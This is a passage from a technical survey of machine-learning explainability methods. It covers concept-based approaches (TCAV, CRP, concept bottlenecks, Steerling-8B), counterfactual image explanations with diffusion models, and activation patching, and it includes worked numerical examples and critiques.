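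Summing attributions over the whole answer hides how one part led to another. Suppose a prompt mentions three apples at four dollars each, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" before it gives the answer "12". An attribution for the last token may assign nearly all the weight to the calculation and almost none to the prompt, where the numbers came from. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which deals with models that take both images and text, therefore estimates how much each token contributes directly to every later one. It then traces these contributions through the intermediate reasoning back to the input.

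*DeltaTrace* (2026) masks chosen tokens of the prompt, keeps the model's original response fixed, and measures how much less probable a chosen part of that response becomes. It then uses a single backward pass to divide the difference among the masked tokens, with scores that add up to the whole difference. The method explains the effect of a perturbation, but its calculation is much closer to that of a gradient method, so it doesn't fit entirely into either category.

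Fixing the response brings back the problem of the first worked function. If someone masks the "four" in the prompt but leaves "3 × 4 = 12" in the response, the final "12" is still easy to predict from the written calculation. The score for the prompt is then close to zero, just as it was for "wonderful" when "engaging" was also there. Scoring the reasoning along with the answer helps, since the "4" in the calculation becomes less likely without the prompt. But the method still measures only the probability of one particular text, not how the model might have reasoned with a different prompt.

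## Explaining through human concepts

Concept-based methods give explanations in terms of properties that people can name, such as a zebra's stripes, rather than pixels or words. The label "concept-based" specifies only the unit of explanation (the fifth of the seven questions) and leaves the other six open.

### TCAV, a gradient in the direction of a concept

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a five-step method for measuring how much a class score depends on a human concept.

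1. The user collects example pictures of a concept, such as striped objects, and a second set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 examples from an image search were enough.
2. The network processes both sets, and the user records its activations at one chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector v.
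4. For each picture x of the class (each zebra, say), a directional derivative gives the change in the class score when the activations move very slightly along v:

   S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations and h for the rest of the network, from that layer up to the class score.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, the concept vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra pictures.

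| Picture | Gradient | Derivative along v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (1, −2) | −1.0 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.8. Because the score uses only the signs, it doesn't reflect that the average derivative is 0.26 or that the derivative with the largest magnitude is negative. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead.

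The score also depends on where the linear classifier puts its boundary. With v = (0.8, 0.6), the derivative for the third picture becomes −0.2 and the score drops to 0.6. Even a random set of pictures produces some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In one layer, this filtered out a spurious high score for "dotted" in zebras. But the test varies only the random pictures, not the concept pictures. If most of the striped examples show animals, all 500 vectors will partly represent "animal".

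TCAV also inherits a weakness of the plain gradient. If the two neurons fed the capped function from the film review example, min(1, x₁ + x₂), the derivative at (1, 1) would be 0 in every direction. TCAV would then count that picture as one where the concept doesn't help.

The best evidence for TCAV comes from a test where the right answer was approximately known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, varying how often the captions were wrong. Each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relies on captions does badly. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. For cabs, every network relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable.

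They then showed 50 people heatmaps from two of these networks and had them rate how much the picture and the caption mattered. The heatmaps, made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, led people to the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The result is striking, but it comes from a single artificial task. The task also favored TCAV, because the researchers already knew which two concepts to test.

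In practice, an expert can supply the list. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight.

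Kim and colleagues call TCAV "a type of global perturbation method" because it moves data points towards a concept. But the move is infinitely small and TCAV measures its effect with a derivative, so TCAV is a gradient method by operation. It takes the derivative along a direction inside the network, whereas a heatmap takes it with respect to each pixel. Integrated Gradients has the same kind of double label. The surveys in Speith's table would have had less trouble placing TCAV if they had separated the unit from the operation.

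### Concept Relevance Propagation and the local/global distinction

TCAV users have to choose a concept, such as stripes, before they can test for it. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts instead from the model's own channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the picture. Ordinary LRP passes the class score back through all channels at once. CRP blocks all channels of a layer except the chosen ones, so only their relevance reaches the pixels.

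For example, suppose a picture has two pixels and a "dog" score of 10, of which 6 passes through a "fur" channel and 4 through an "eye" channel.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through "fur" | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Through "eye" | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The separate rows show that fur contributes more than the eye, and that most of fur's contribution comes from pixel 1. The ordinary heatmap could suggest that the model mainly uses the eye, because pixel 2 matters most there.

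*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* pairs each heatmap with the example pictures in which the channel had the highest relevance. Earlier methods chose the pictures with the highest activation, but a channel can respond strongly to a picture without contributing to the prediction. Relevance also depends on the class, so one channel can have different example pictures for different classes. In one layer of the image classifier VGG-16, the 12 picture segments for channel 274 and the class "dog" all suggest fur.

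The same backward pass can start from a channel instead of a class. For a picture of a colourful bird called a bee-eater, a channel that seems to detect an animal on a branch got most of its relevance from channels in lower layers for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

The paper calls the approach "glocal". The heatmaps and the ranking of channels concern one prediction (local), while the example pictures come from a whole dataset and show what a channel does in general (global). CRP is therefore both local and global under the third question. TCAV also blurs the distinction, because it computes a local derivative for each picture and then counts over a class. Its result covers more than one output but less than the whole model, so it is closest to the "cohort" that Sokol and Flach placed between local and global. In both cases, "local" and "global" describe parts of the procedure better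 than the method as a whole.

The weak point of CRP is that it doesn't name the concepts. The researchers chose names such as "fur" after looking at example pictures, and they admit that this was subjective. For the Northern Flicker, they named two channels "dots", so either the model splits one concept across two channels or the channels differ in a way the names don't capture. A dozen pictures also can't rule out that a channel responds to something else as well.

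### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

With TCAV and CRP, people look for concepts in a model that nobody trained to have them. A concept bottleneck model has them by design. One part of the model, c, estimates a list of named concepts from the input, and a second part, g, predicts the output from this list alone:

prediction = g(c(x))

Suppose a bird classifier estimates three concepts: red stripe on the head 0.9, dotted plumage 0.8 and webbed feet 0.1. If g is linear with weights 2, 1.5 and −3 for "Northern Flicker", the score is 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.7, and each term is the exact contribution of one concept. A person who sees that the bird has no red stripe can set that value to 0, which removes the stripe's contribution of 1.8 and lowers the score to 0.9.

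*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) credits the design to Koh and colleagues (2020). Developers can train the two parts one after the other or together. Either way, they need training data labelled with the concepts, and the model cannot use information that the list of concepts leaves out. For example, if two species differ only in their beaks and no concept describes beaks, the model cannot tell them apart.

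Training both parts together lets the model get around this limit. The concept estimates are numbers, and small differences between them can carry information unrelated to the concept's name, a problem called leakage. For example, c might return 0.80 for dotted plumage when the background is forest and 0.83 when it is water, and g could use the difference to recognise the habitat. The explanation's arithmetic is still correct, but "dotted plumage" no longer describes everything the number contains. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender, which an auditor looking for discrimination would miss.

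One of several replies to this objection is to train g on the true labels instead of the estimates, so that it never learns to use hidden signals. This addresses the cause directly, but g is then not exposed to c's errors until after training, and it is again fully limited to the information in the concept list.

The other main response is to give the extra information its own channel. A hybrid bottleneck adds a side channel z, so the prediction becomes g(c(x), z(x)) and training is less likely to encode that information in the named concepts. Gao and colleagues describe a language model of this type, CB-LLM, which uses adversarial training to remove concept information from z. The drawback is that the model may now rely mostly on the side channel, whose contents are unlabeled.

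Another variant, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a whole vector instead of one number. Gao and colleagues present this as a way to capture more nuance. It probably also leaves more room for leakage, since a vector can hold much more information than how dotted the plumage is.

### A causal criterion for "intrinsic"

Concept bottlenecks are a standard example of ante-hoc explanation, but only half of the model is interpretable by design. Anyone can follow g, which predicts the class from the concepts, while c, which predicts the concepts from the input, is usually an ordinary neural network. Finding out why c detected a red stripe requires a heatmap or some other post-hoc method. The opaque part of the model now predicts concepts instead of the class, which helps if people can check the concepts by eye.

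In an April 2026 survey, Gao and colleagues classify methods by causal role instead of timing. They call a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the model's critical computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output. The bird classifier meets this definition because changing the red stripe value changes the score. The definition excludes a separate text generator that writes reasons for a classifier's decisions, even if developers build both at the same time, because editing the reasons would not change the decision.

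But the criterion is too broad if applied literally. The "fur" channel in VGG-16 also lies on the computation path, and switching it off should change the "dog" score, yet the CRP paper calls the method post-hoc. Unlike the channel, the red stripe variable was designed to mean one thing. So the criterion still depends on how the component became interpretable, which is close to the old question about the stage.

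The survey's own categories are similarly loose. It sorts intrinsic designs into five families: computations that people can read directly, variables aligned with concepts, representations split into separate parts, models divided into modules, and training that encourages sparse connections or activations. The last family includes gated layers such as SwiGLU, which many ordinary language models use, including the Llama models. Few people would call those models interpretable.

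Side channels are the hard case for the criterion. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that hybrid models blur the line and still class them as intrinsic designs that trade "partial structural fidelity" for capability. That label is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of a prediction depends on the named concepts. If they account for 2% of a prediction and the side channel accounts for 98%, editing a concept still alters the output, so the model meets the criterion even though its concepts explain almost nothing. The criterion needs to be paired with a measure of the share of each prediction that goes through the named concepts.

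### Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, August 2026) describes Steerling-8B, probably the largest test so far of a concept bottleneck in a language model. The model has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens rather than always predict the next one, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens.

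The concept module sits between the transformer and the final layer that scores the possible tokens. It splits the hidden state h, the vector that would normally go straight to the final layer, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

- k is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,700 known concepts, each with a name and labels in the training data.
- u is the same for unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. There are three times as many of them.
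- ε is the residual, meaning whatever k and u leave over.

Because the final layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of its known, unknown and residual parts. In the later versions, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active for each token, which keeps the list short enough to read.

This exactness is less impressive than it looks, because the residual is defined as the remainder, so the three parts always add up to the original h. In normal use, the output is the same as it would be without the module. One could get an equally exact sum in any language model by choosing any set of vectors and calling the remainder a residual. Editing k changes the output only if one holds ε fixed. Steerling differs in its training, which penalised wrong concept estimates and randomly dropped the residual (at a rate of 10%, later 30%) so that the model would learn to work without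 it.

The paper measures how well this worked by the "concept contribution", the share of each prediction that does not come from the residual. For the model before instruction tuning it is 0.876. But the formula counts known and unknown concepts together:

contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

If the known concepts contributed 1, the unknown ones 6 and the residual 1, the result would be 7/8 = 0.875, although concepts with human names would account for only one eighth of the prediction. Their true share may be much higher, but the result doesn't separate it from the share of the unknown concepts. Someone reading an explanation needs to know the share of the named concepts.

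The paper compares Steerling's capability with that of open models of similar size, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
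| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling is about 11% below the average of the other models in the first column, in line with the paper's claim of roughly 10%, and about 26% below in the second. Part of the gap is due to the other models using 2 to 16 times as much computation. It is unclear how much, because there is no otherwise identical model trained on the same data without the module.

The paper does compare such twins at smaller scale. Guide Labs trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models, each with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The loss (prediction error) fell at least as fast with the module as without it, and the paper concludes that interpretability carries a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The relative penalty plausibly shrinks, since the module would make up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but makes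 up only 4% of Steerling. But the paper also acknowledges that the oversized module makes the smallest models look worse than they should, which exaggerates the later improvement. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72.

More surprisingly, the paper claims that models become easier to understand as they grow, because all four of its interpretability measures improve with computation. Training directly minimises two of these measures and also encourages improvement in a third, the concept contribution, so we should expect all three to improve. The fourth is better evidence because training does not directly reward it. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a concept promotes most fit the concept's name. This score also rises with scale, and Steerling reaches 3.77.

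### The argument against post-hoc methods

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also argues that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee good explanations. It requires any faithful attribution to meet two conditions, agreement and validity, and adds three more for a good explanation. The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation (nativeness), their descriptions must be correct (interpretation), and together they must account for a stated share of the prediction (coverage). Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it does not ensure that any of these five conditions hold.

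The argument is strongest against probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect a concept. A probe can find grammatical number in the activations even if the model never uses that information. The argument applies less to TCAV, which also takes a derivative to measure whether the output responds to changes along the direction the probe finds. But TCAV doesn't show that real inputs ever move the activations in that direction.

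Training can produce many models that are equally accurate but work differently inside, which is known as multiplicity. Even a faithful explanation therefore describes just one arbitrary model out of many. Steerling's recipe fixes the list of concepts in advance, so explanations of two training runs would at least use the same vocabulary. Multiplicity matters to someone who wants to learn about the task from the model, but much less to a loan applicant whom a particular model rejected, because the explanation should describe that model and isn't wrong just because others exist.

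The main weakness of the argument is that a method that cannot guarantee faithfulness may still be faithful in a given case. Researchers can test this by intervening on the model, as Kim and colleagues did with their captions. Gao and colleagues, who favour intrinsic designs, grant that post-hoc methods based on causal interventions are more faithful locally, but they object that the results are too fine-grained to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

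Steerling does not fully meet the conditions either. It scores input tokens using Integrated Gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. But the paper defines its target quantity as the drop in output when one token is missing, which is what occlusion measures. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients disagreed in the film review example, and using a baseline the model was trained on does not remove that disagreement. Training also includes only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real token, never a mixture such as 40% of one and 60% of the other, so the paper's claim that the path runs through states the model was trained on is incorrect.

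Building concepts into the architecture did not make them reliable controls, and the model also had to be trained for steering. Steering means adding a concept's vector to the hidden states to push the text towards that concept. After the main training, about a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active however strongly the researchers added them. Naming the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of concept and text quality, scoring 1.156 out of 2 against 1.020 for steering. According to the paper, steering fell short because the model's earlier training had not included such additions. Guide Labs then added short training phases that included them, and the steering score rose to 1.148.

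Steerling's third kind of explanation, a list of similar training texts, is further from the ideal. A separate model produced the vectors in the search index, and a small trained network converts Steerling's hidden states into the same format. Under the sixth question, this is a trained explainer attached to the model, much like the post-hoc tools the paper criticises.

There are still reasons to train models with explanation in mind, since masked training makes removed words less unnatural for the model and named concepts give an auditor something to edit. But a model that counts as inherently interpretable here combines a built-in concept layer, a gradient method from 2017 and a learned search tool, so the stage has to be stated separately for each explanation. According to the paper, earlier work used masking during fine-tuning, so a finished model can acquire one of the conditions later.

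### Where the concepts come from

The methods differ most on the sixth question, who supplies the vocabulary. The table also gives their answers on stage and operation.

| Method | Source of the concepts | Stage | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | the user's example pictures | post-hoc | derivative along a vector |
| CRP | the model's channels, which people name afterwards | post-hoc | backward pass through chosen channels |
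| Concept bottleneck | labels in the training data | ante-hoc | prediction from concept values |
| Hybrid bottleneck | labels, plus an unnamed side channel | ante-hoc | the same, with a remainder |
| Codebook features | the model, during training | ante-hoc | hidden states built from a fixed set of vectors |
| Steerling-8B | a language model's labels for text, plus unnamed concepts | ante-hoc | exact sum with a residual |

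Six methods that explain through concepts have no stage or operation in common, and some of their "concepts" have no name. When a survey groups them as "concept-based", readers learn what the explanation will look like but little about what could be wrong with it.

The TCAV paper left automatic concept discovery, which might reveal concepts no user would have thought to test, to future work. Gao and colleagues describe codebook features, which force a language model to build its hidden states from a few vectors in a learned list. These vectors are often understandable without any labels, but the tests used fairly small models. CoCoMix trains a new model to predict concepts along with the next token. It takes those concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a post-hoc tool that splits activations into features. An ante-hoc model can thus get its concepts from a post-hoc method.

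Guide Labs looked for concepts in the training text instead of in a model. Its pipeline, Atlas, cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one. Further steps grouped and named the resulting tags, about 500 million in total, and reduced them to the concept library. A smaller model then labelled the full training data. The labels cover what people write about, such as topics and tone, but a language model may not compute in those terms, and the large unknown part of Steerling suggests that it often does not.

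A language model named the concepts, so the names could sound convincing and still be wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* tested this with human annotators. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept and tried to name it. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they did not in 17%. Eight annotators then rated names without knowing their source. The Atlas names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. The Atlas names are therefore about as good as human ones, at least for the 34 concepts in this second test. The study concerns the word lists, not the variables inside Steerling that carry the same names.

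## Explaining a classifier with generated counterfactual images

A concept bottleneck lets someone change a concept's value and see how the prediction changes. A counterfactual explanation instead starts from a different prediction and gives the smallest change to the input that would produce it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is denied a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can use this information without understanding the model.

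### Searching for the nearest input

Suppose a lender's model computes a score from income and debt, both in thousands of pounds, and approves a loan if the score is at least 30:

f = income − 3 × debt

An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 scores 15. Raising the income to 45 would bring the score to 30, and so would paying off the whole debt. To compare these changes, Wachter and colleagues divide each one by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies in the data. If the deviation is 10 for income and 2 for debt, the distances are 15/10 = 1.5 and 5/2 = 2.5, so the explanation uses the income change because its distance is smaller. Without the division, the distances would be 15 and 5, and the explanation would use the debt change.

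For an input x, a target output y′ and a distance d, the search looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving away from the original. In the loan example, λ = 0.01 gives an income of £40,000, which is too low, and λ = 1 gives £44,950. The search therefore increases λ until the output is close enough to the target.

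This formula does not require x′ to be a possible input. Wachter and colleagues tried it with a plain squared distance on a model that predicts law students' grades. The race variable can only be 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted the variable to 0 and 1, the counterfactuals changed Black students' race to white, which is evidence that the model depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the model's dependencies.

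### Why the search fails on images

Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the score has to rise by 1 to change the class. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score is enough, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, and nobody would notice a 1% change in brightness. Turning 100 black pixels with positive weights white would also raise the score by 1, and that change would be visible. The squared distance is 1 for the invisible change and 100 for the visible one, so a search that minimises squared distance will choose the invisible one. Minimising the sum of absolute changes wouldn't favour the visible change either, because the sum is 100 for both.

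Real networks are more complex, but they are vulnerable to the same kind of change. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples and mostly study them as attacks. Wachter and colleagues recognised that their method and these attacks solve essentially the same problem, and warned that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until someone could describe what real images look like. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements: the prediction must change, the new image must be close to the original, and it must look plausible. An adversarial example can meet the first two without explaining anything to a person.

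### Adding a generator

A generative model trained on many pictures can help make counterfactuals plausible, because the search can be limited to pictures the model could produce. Early methods used autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short code and reconstruct it, or generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. *Explaining in Style* (2021) trained a GAN with the classifier in the loop, because a generator trained without it may fail to reproduce the subtle details the classifier relies on. Oueslati and colleagues write that GANs are often unstable to train and that autoencoders often produce blurry pictures.

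Most recent methods use diffusion models instead. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures and can turn pure noise into a new picture by doing so repeatedly. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which edits a picture in five steps.

1. It mixes the picture x with random noise ε, which removes fine detail but keeps the coarse structure:

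   z = √α × x + √(1 − α) × ε

   The smaller α is, the more noise there is. DiME stops at step 60 of 200.
2. The diffusion model removes all the noise from a copy of z. This gives a clean estimate of the final picture, which is necessary because the classifier was never trained on noisy ones.
3. The classifier processes the clean estimate, and DiME computes the gradient of a loss with two parts. One measures how far the prediction is from the target class, and the other how different the estimate looks from the original.
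4. The diffusion model removes one step of noise from z, and DiME shifts the result against the gradient:

   new z = μ(z) − Σ(z) × ∇L + random noise

Here μ(z) is the diffusion model's average prediction for the next picture, Σ(z) is its variance, and ∇L is the gradient from step 3, rescaled for the noise level.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left. If the classifier's decision has not changed, it starts again with more weight on the target class.

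DiME is slow because of step 2. The clean estimate takes about 60 runs of the diffusion model at first, then 59, and so on, which adds up to roughly the 1,800 runs per explanation that Jeanneret and colleagues report.

On CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes/no labels, DiME changed the decision of a DenseNet-121 classifier for 97.6% of pictures for "smile" and 98.9% for "young". For comparison on "smile", DiVE, an earlier method that edits a compressed code, was run long enough to reach a success rate of 92.0%. In this comparison, the FID, which measures how far the edited pictures are statistically from real ones, was 3.17 for DiME and 36.8 for DiVE. A face recognition network matched the edited picture to the original person in 98.3% of cases for DiME and 73.4% for DiVE.

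### What the generator adds

These measures show that the pictures look real and that the decision changes, but not which of the visible changes mattered to the classifier. Suppose the people who smile in the training photographs also tend to narrow their eyes, while the classifier uses only the mouth. A diffusion model that draws a smile will probably narrow the eyes too, because that makes the face more realistic. Someone who sees the result could reasonably conclude that the classifier uses the eyes. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) raised an early form of this objection, arguing that a generator trained only on observed data reproduces the correlations in that data rather than showing what would happen if someone changed one feature.

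When Jeanneret and colleagues ran the diffusion model without guidance from the classifier, it still changed the classifier's decision for 8.6% of pictures, compared with 97.9% for the full method on the same small test set. The classifier's gradient is therefore responsible for most of the successes. But an edit that changes the decision by altering the mouth can also alter the eyes unnecessarily.

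Jeanneret and colleagues point out that counting how many labelled attributes change can penalize a good explanation. If the classifier relies on a correlated attribute, the explanation should change that attribute too, which raises the count. They propose a measure called Correlation Difference, which compares each attribute's correlation with smiling in the dataset's labels and in the edits, then adds up the differences. By this measure, DiME (2.30) is barely better than DiVE (2.36).

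However, this measure compares the edits with the dataset, not with the classifier. A generator that narrows the eyes exactly as often as the correlation in the photographs implies would get a perfect score for that attribute, even if the classifier ignored eyes. A more direct check would be to paste the original eyes back into the edited picture and rerun the classifier. This is occlusion applied to the edit, so it would fail as it did in the film review example if each of two changes were enough on its own to change the classifier's output.

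### Tests with a planted shortcut

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) built cases in which they knew what the classifier had learned. In one, they added a mark like a copyright tag to CelebA photographs so that the mark correlated with smiling. In another, they used Camelyon17 tissue images in which all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another, so a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

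They checked whether each successful edit also changed the decision of a second network, which started from different weights and was trained to imitate the classifier. An edit that exploits a quirk of one network should usually fail this test. They also simulated a user who knows the truth, sees the counterfactuals and corrects the training data. The "gain" is the percentage of the classifier's errors that disappear after retraining. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the gain is 50%.

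The table shows the results as percentages. ACE passes the gradients of an adversarial search through a diffusion model. FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), replaces DiME's slow second step with a one-step estimate. According to *FiRe* (2026), this estimate can make the gradients unstable. SCE is Bender and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Tag: decision changed | Tag: also in second network | Tag: gain | Tissue: decision changed | Tissue: also in second network | Tissue: gain |
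|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 37.8 | 56.5 | 29.2 | 7.0 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 93.0 | 44.6 | −3.8 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.3 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 16.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 69.6 | 53.0 | 100.0 | 22.0 |

DiME changed the decision for most pictures with the tag, but only about one in eight of those edits also worked on the second network. So using a generator does not rule out adversarial edits, because a classifier can have local quirks even among realistic pictures. The low gain suggests that the simulated user learned almost nothing from DiME's edits.

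SCE searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier, though it also requires the original's decision to change. Its perfect scores are therefore less impressive, because the second network is also a copy trained to imitate the classifier. The gain is better evidence, and SCE also has the highest gain, but its developers ran these tests themselves.

SCE also looks for a second counterfactual that doesn't repeat the first one's changes. For a classifier that detects blond hair, one edit darkened the hair and another added a beard. If the hair stays blond in the second picture, the beard can't be a by-product of darkening the hair. The second edit may still have added other masculine features along with the beard.

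### Attempts to separate the two models

One reply is to state in advance which attributes influence which others. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) generates counterfactuals from such a causal model. It found that a CelebA attractiveness classifier was biased with respect to pale skin but not wearing a necklace. The causal model gives a reason why changing one attribute also changes others, but the conclusion is only as reliable as that model.

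*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) objects that methods with an outside generator neglect the classifier's own features and decision boundaries. Its method, Mirror-CFE, takes the activations just before the classifier's last layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat, and moves them straight across it. The classifier alone determines where the counterfactual lies, but a trained generator still has to turn the new activations into a picture, and presumably has to fill in whatever they leave out. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained this generator to stay close to the original picture, it began to produce adversarial examples, so they instead required distances between pictures to be proportional to distances between activations.

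The newest methods mostly restrict where the generator can make changes. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to confine edits to relevant regions. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses GradCAM heatmaps for the same purpose. For "smile", CLEAR keeps the top 5% of pixels in the heatmap, reduces them to their largest connected region and adds a small margin. It then restores everything outside that area from the original image.

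An experiment in their paper also gives some of the clearest evidence for the objection. When the classifier received the whole generated image instead of only the editable region, the average number of changed attributes rose from 1.30 to 3.07, while the success rate stayed at 99.6%. So more than half of those changes were not needed to change the decision.

The mask keeps only one connected region, so if a classifier relies on both the mouth and a tag in the corner, the mask may exclude the tag. None of CLEAR's five tasks includes a planted shortcut that would test this. The mask also doesn't separate the two models' contributions within the region.

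CLEAR also measures where the generator and the classifier conflict. Suppose the generator's next step is (1, 0) and the classifier's gradient is (−0.1, 1). The −0.1 points against the generator's step, so CLEAR reduces it by about 20% and uses (−0.08, 1). In the experiments, CLEAR kept 83.3% to 88.8% of the conflicting part. This reduction makes the pictures more natural, but it does not detect the narrowed eyes, which the generator adds without any conflict. It could even hide an odd dependence in the classifier, since it weakens the classifier's influence where that influence points away from ordinary pictures.

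CLEAR does very well by the usual measures. It is 58.1 times as fast as DiME, and in a task that turns sorrel horses into zebras and back, it changed the classifier's decision for 99.9% of pictures, while DiME failed every time. Success rates on such benchmarks can barely improve further, so tests with known shortcuts would now be more informative.

Oueslati and colleagues combine the two models by building a concept bottleneck classifier into the diffusion model. A user can switch a concept on or off and see the picture change. This method needs no outside classifier, but it explains a classifier made for the purpose, so it is little help to someone who has to explain an existing one.

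### Several categories at once

DiME alters the input and checks the output, as perturbation methods do. It also uses the classifier's gradient and returns an example. Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models*, use the same dimensions as Speith. They classify diffusion counterfactuals as post-hoc, local and visual, and list them separately from input perturbation. They enter "examples" both for how these methods function and for what they return. As a description of how the methods function, "examples" only repeats the result and leaves out the gradient and the diffusion model, which someone would need to know about to judge the explanation.

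Wachter and colleagues claimed that counterfactuals fell outside all earlier taxonomies, because those treated an explanation as an account of a model's internal state. The recipient of a counterfactual indeed gets no such account. But Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with a standard optimiser that needs gradients, so producing the explanation required access to the model's internals. TiME, a later diffusion method, does not need the classifier's gradients, so even methods that generate counterfactuals differ in the access they require.

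The old categories miss how an explainer's training affects its explanations. The photographs used to train DiME's diffusion model determine which edits it can make and which features tend to change together. Two people who train it on different photographs could therefore get different explanations of the same decision by the same classifier.

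## Patching internal components and extracting features with sparse autoencoders

DiME and its successors change the input and check what happens to the output. A researcher with access to the whole network can run the same kind of experiment on the inside, by overwriting a single activation partway through the computation. This is a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by finding out what steps they carry out and which parts are responsible. The parts may be single neurons, whole layers, or attention heads, which are the parallel attention steps within one layer of a transformer.

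### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching compares two inputs that differ in one respect. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) demonstrates it on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. The prompts have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The quantity to explain is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.73 on the test prompts.

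1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the same sentence with a different pair of names.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run.

The result is the part of the gap that this one activation closes:

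recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the score difference is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the recovery is 0.75. Overwriting only the output of head 9 in layer 9 gave a recovery of 1.02, slightly more than the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Two other heads had clearly positive recoveries and one had a strongly negative one, so these numbers are not shares of the output. The paper is a preprint by Munigety, an independent researcher, but earlier work on this task had found the same heads.

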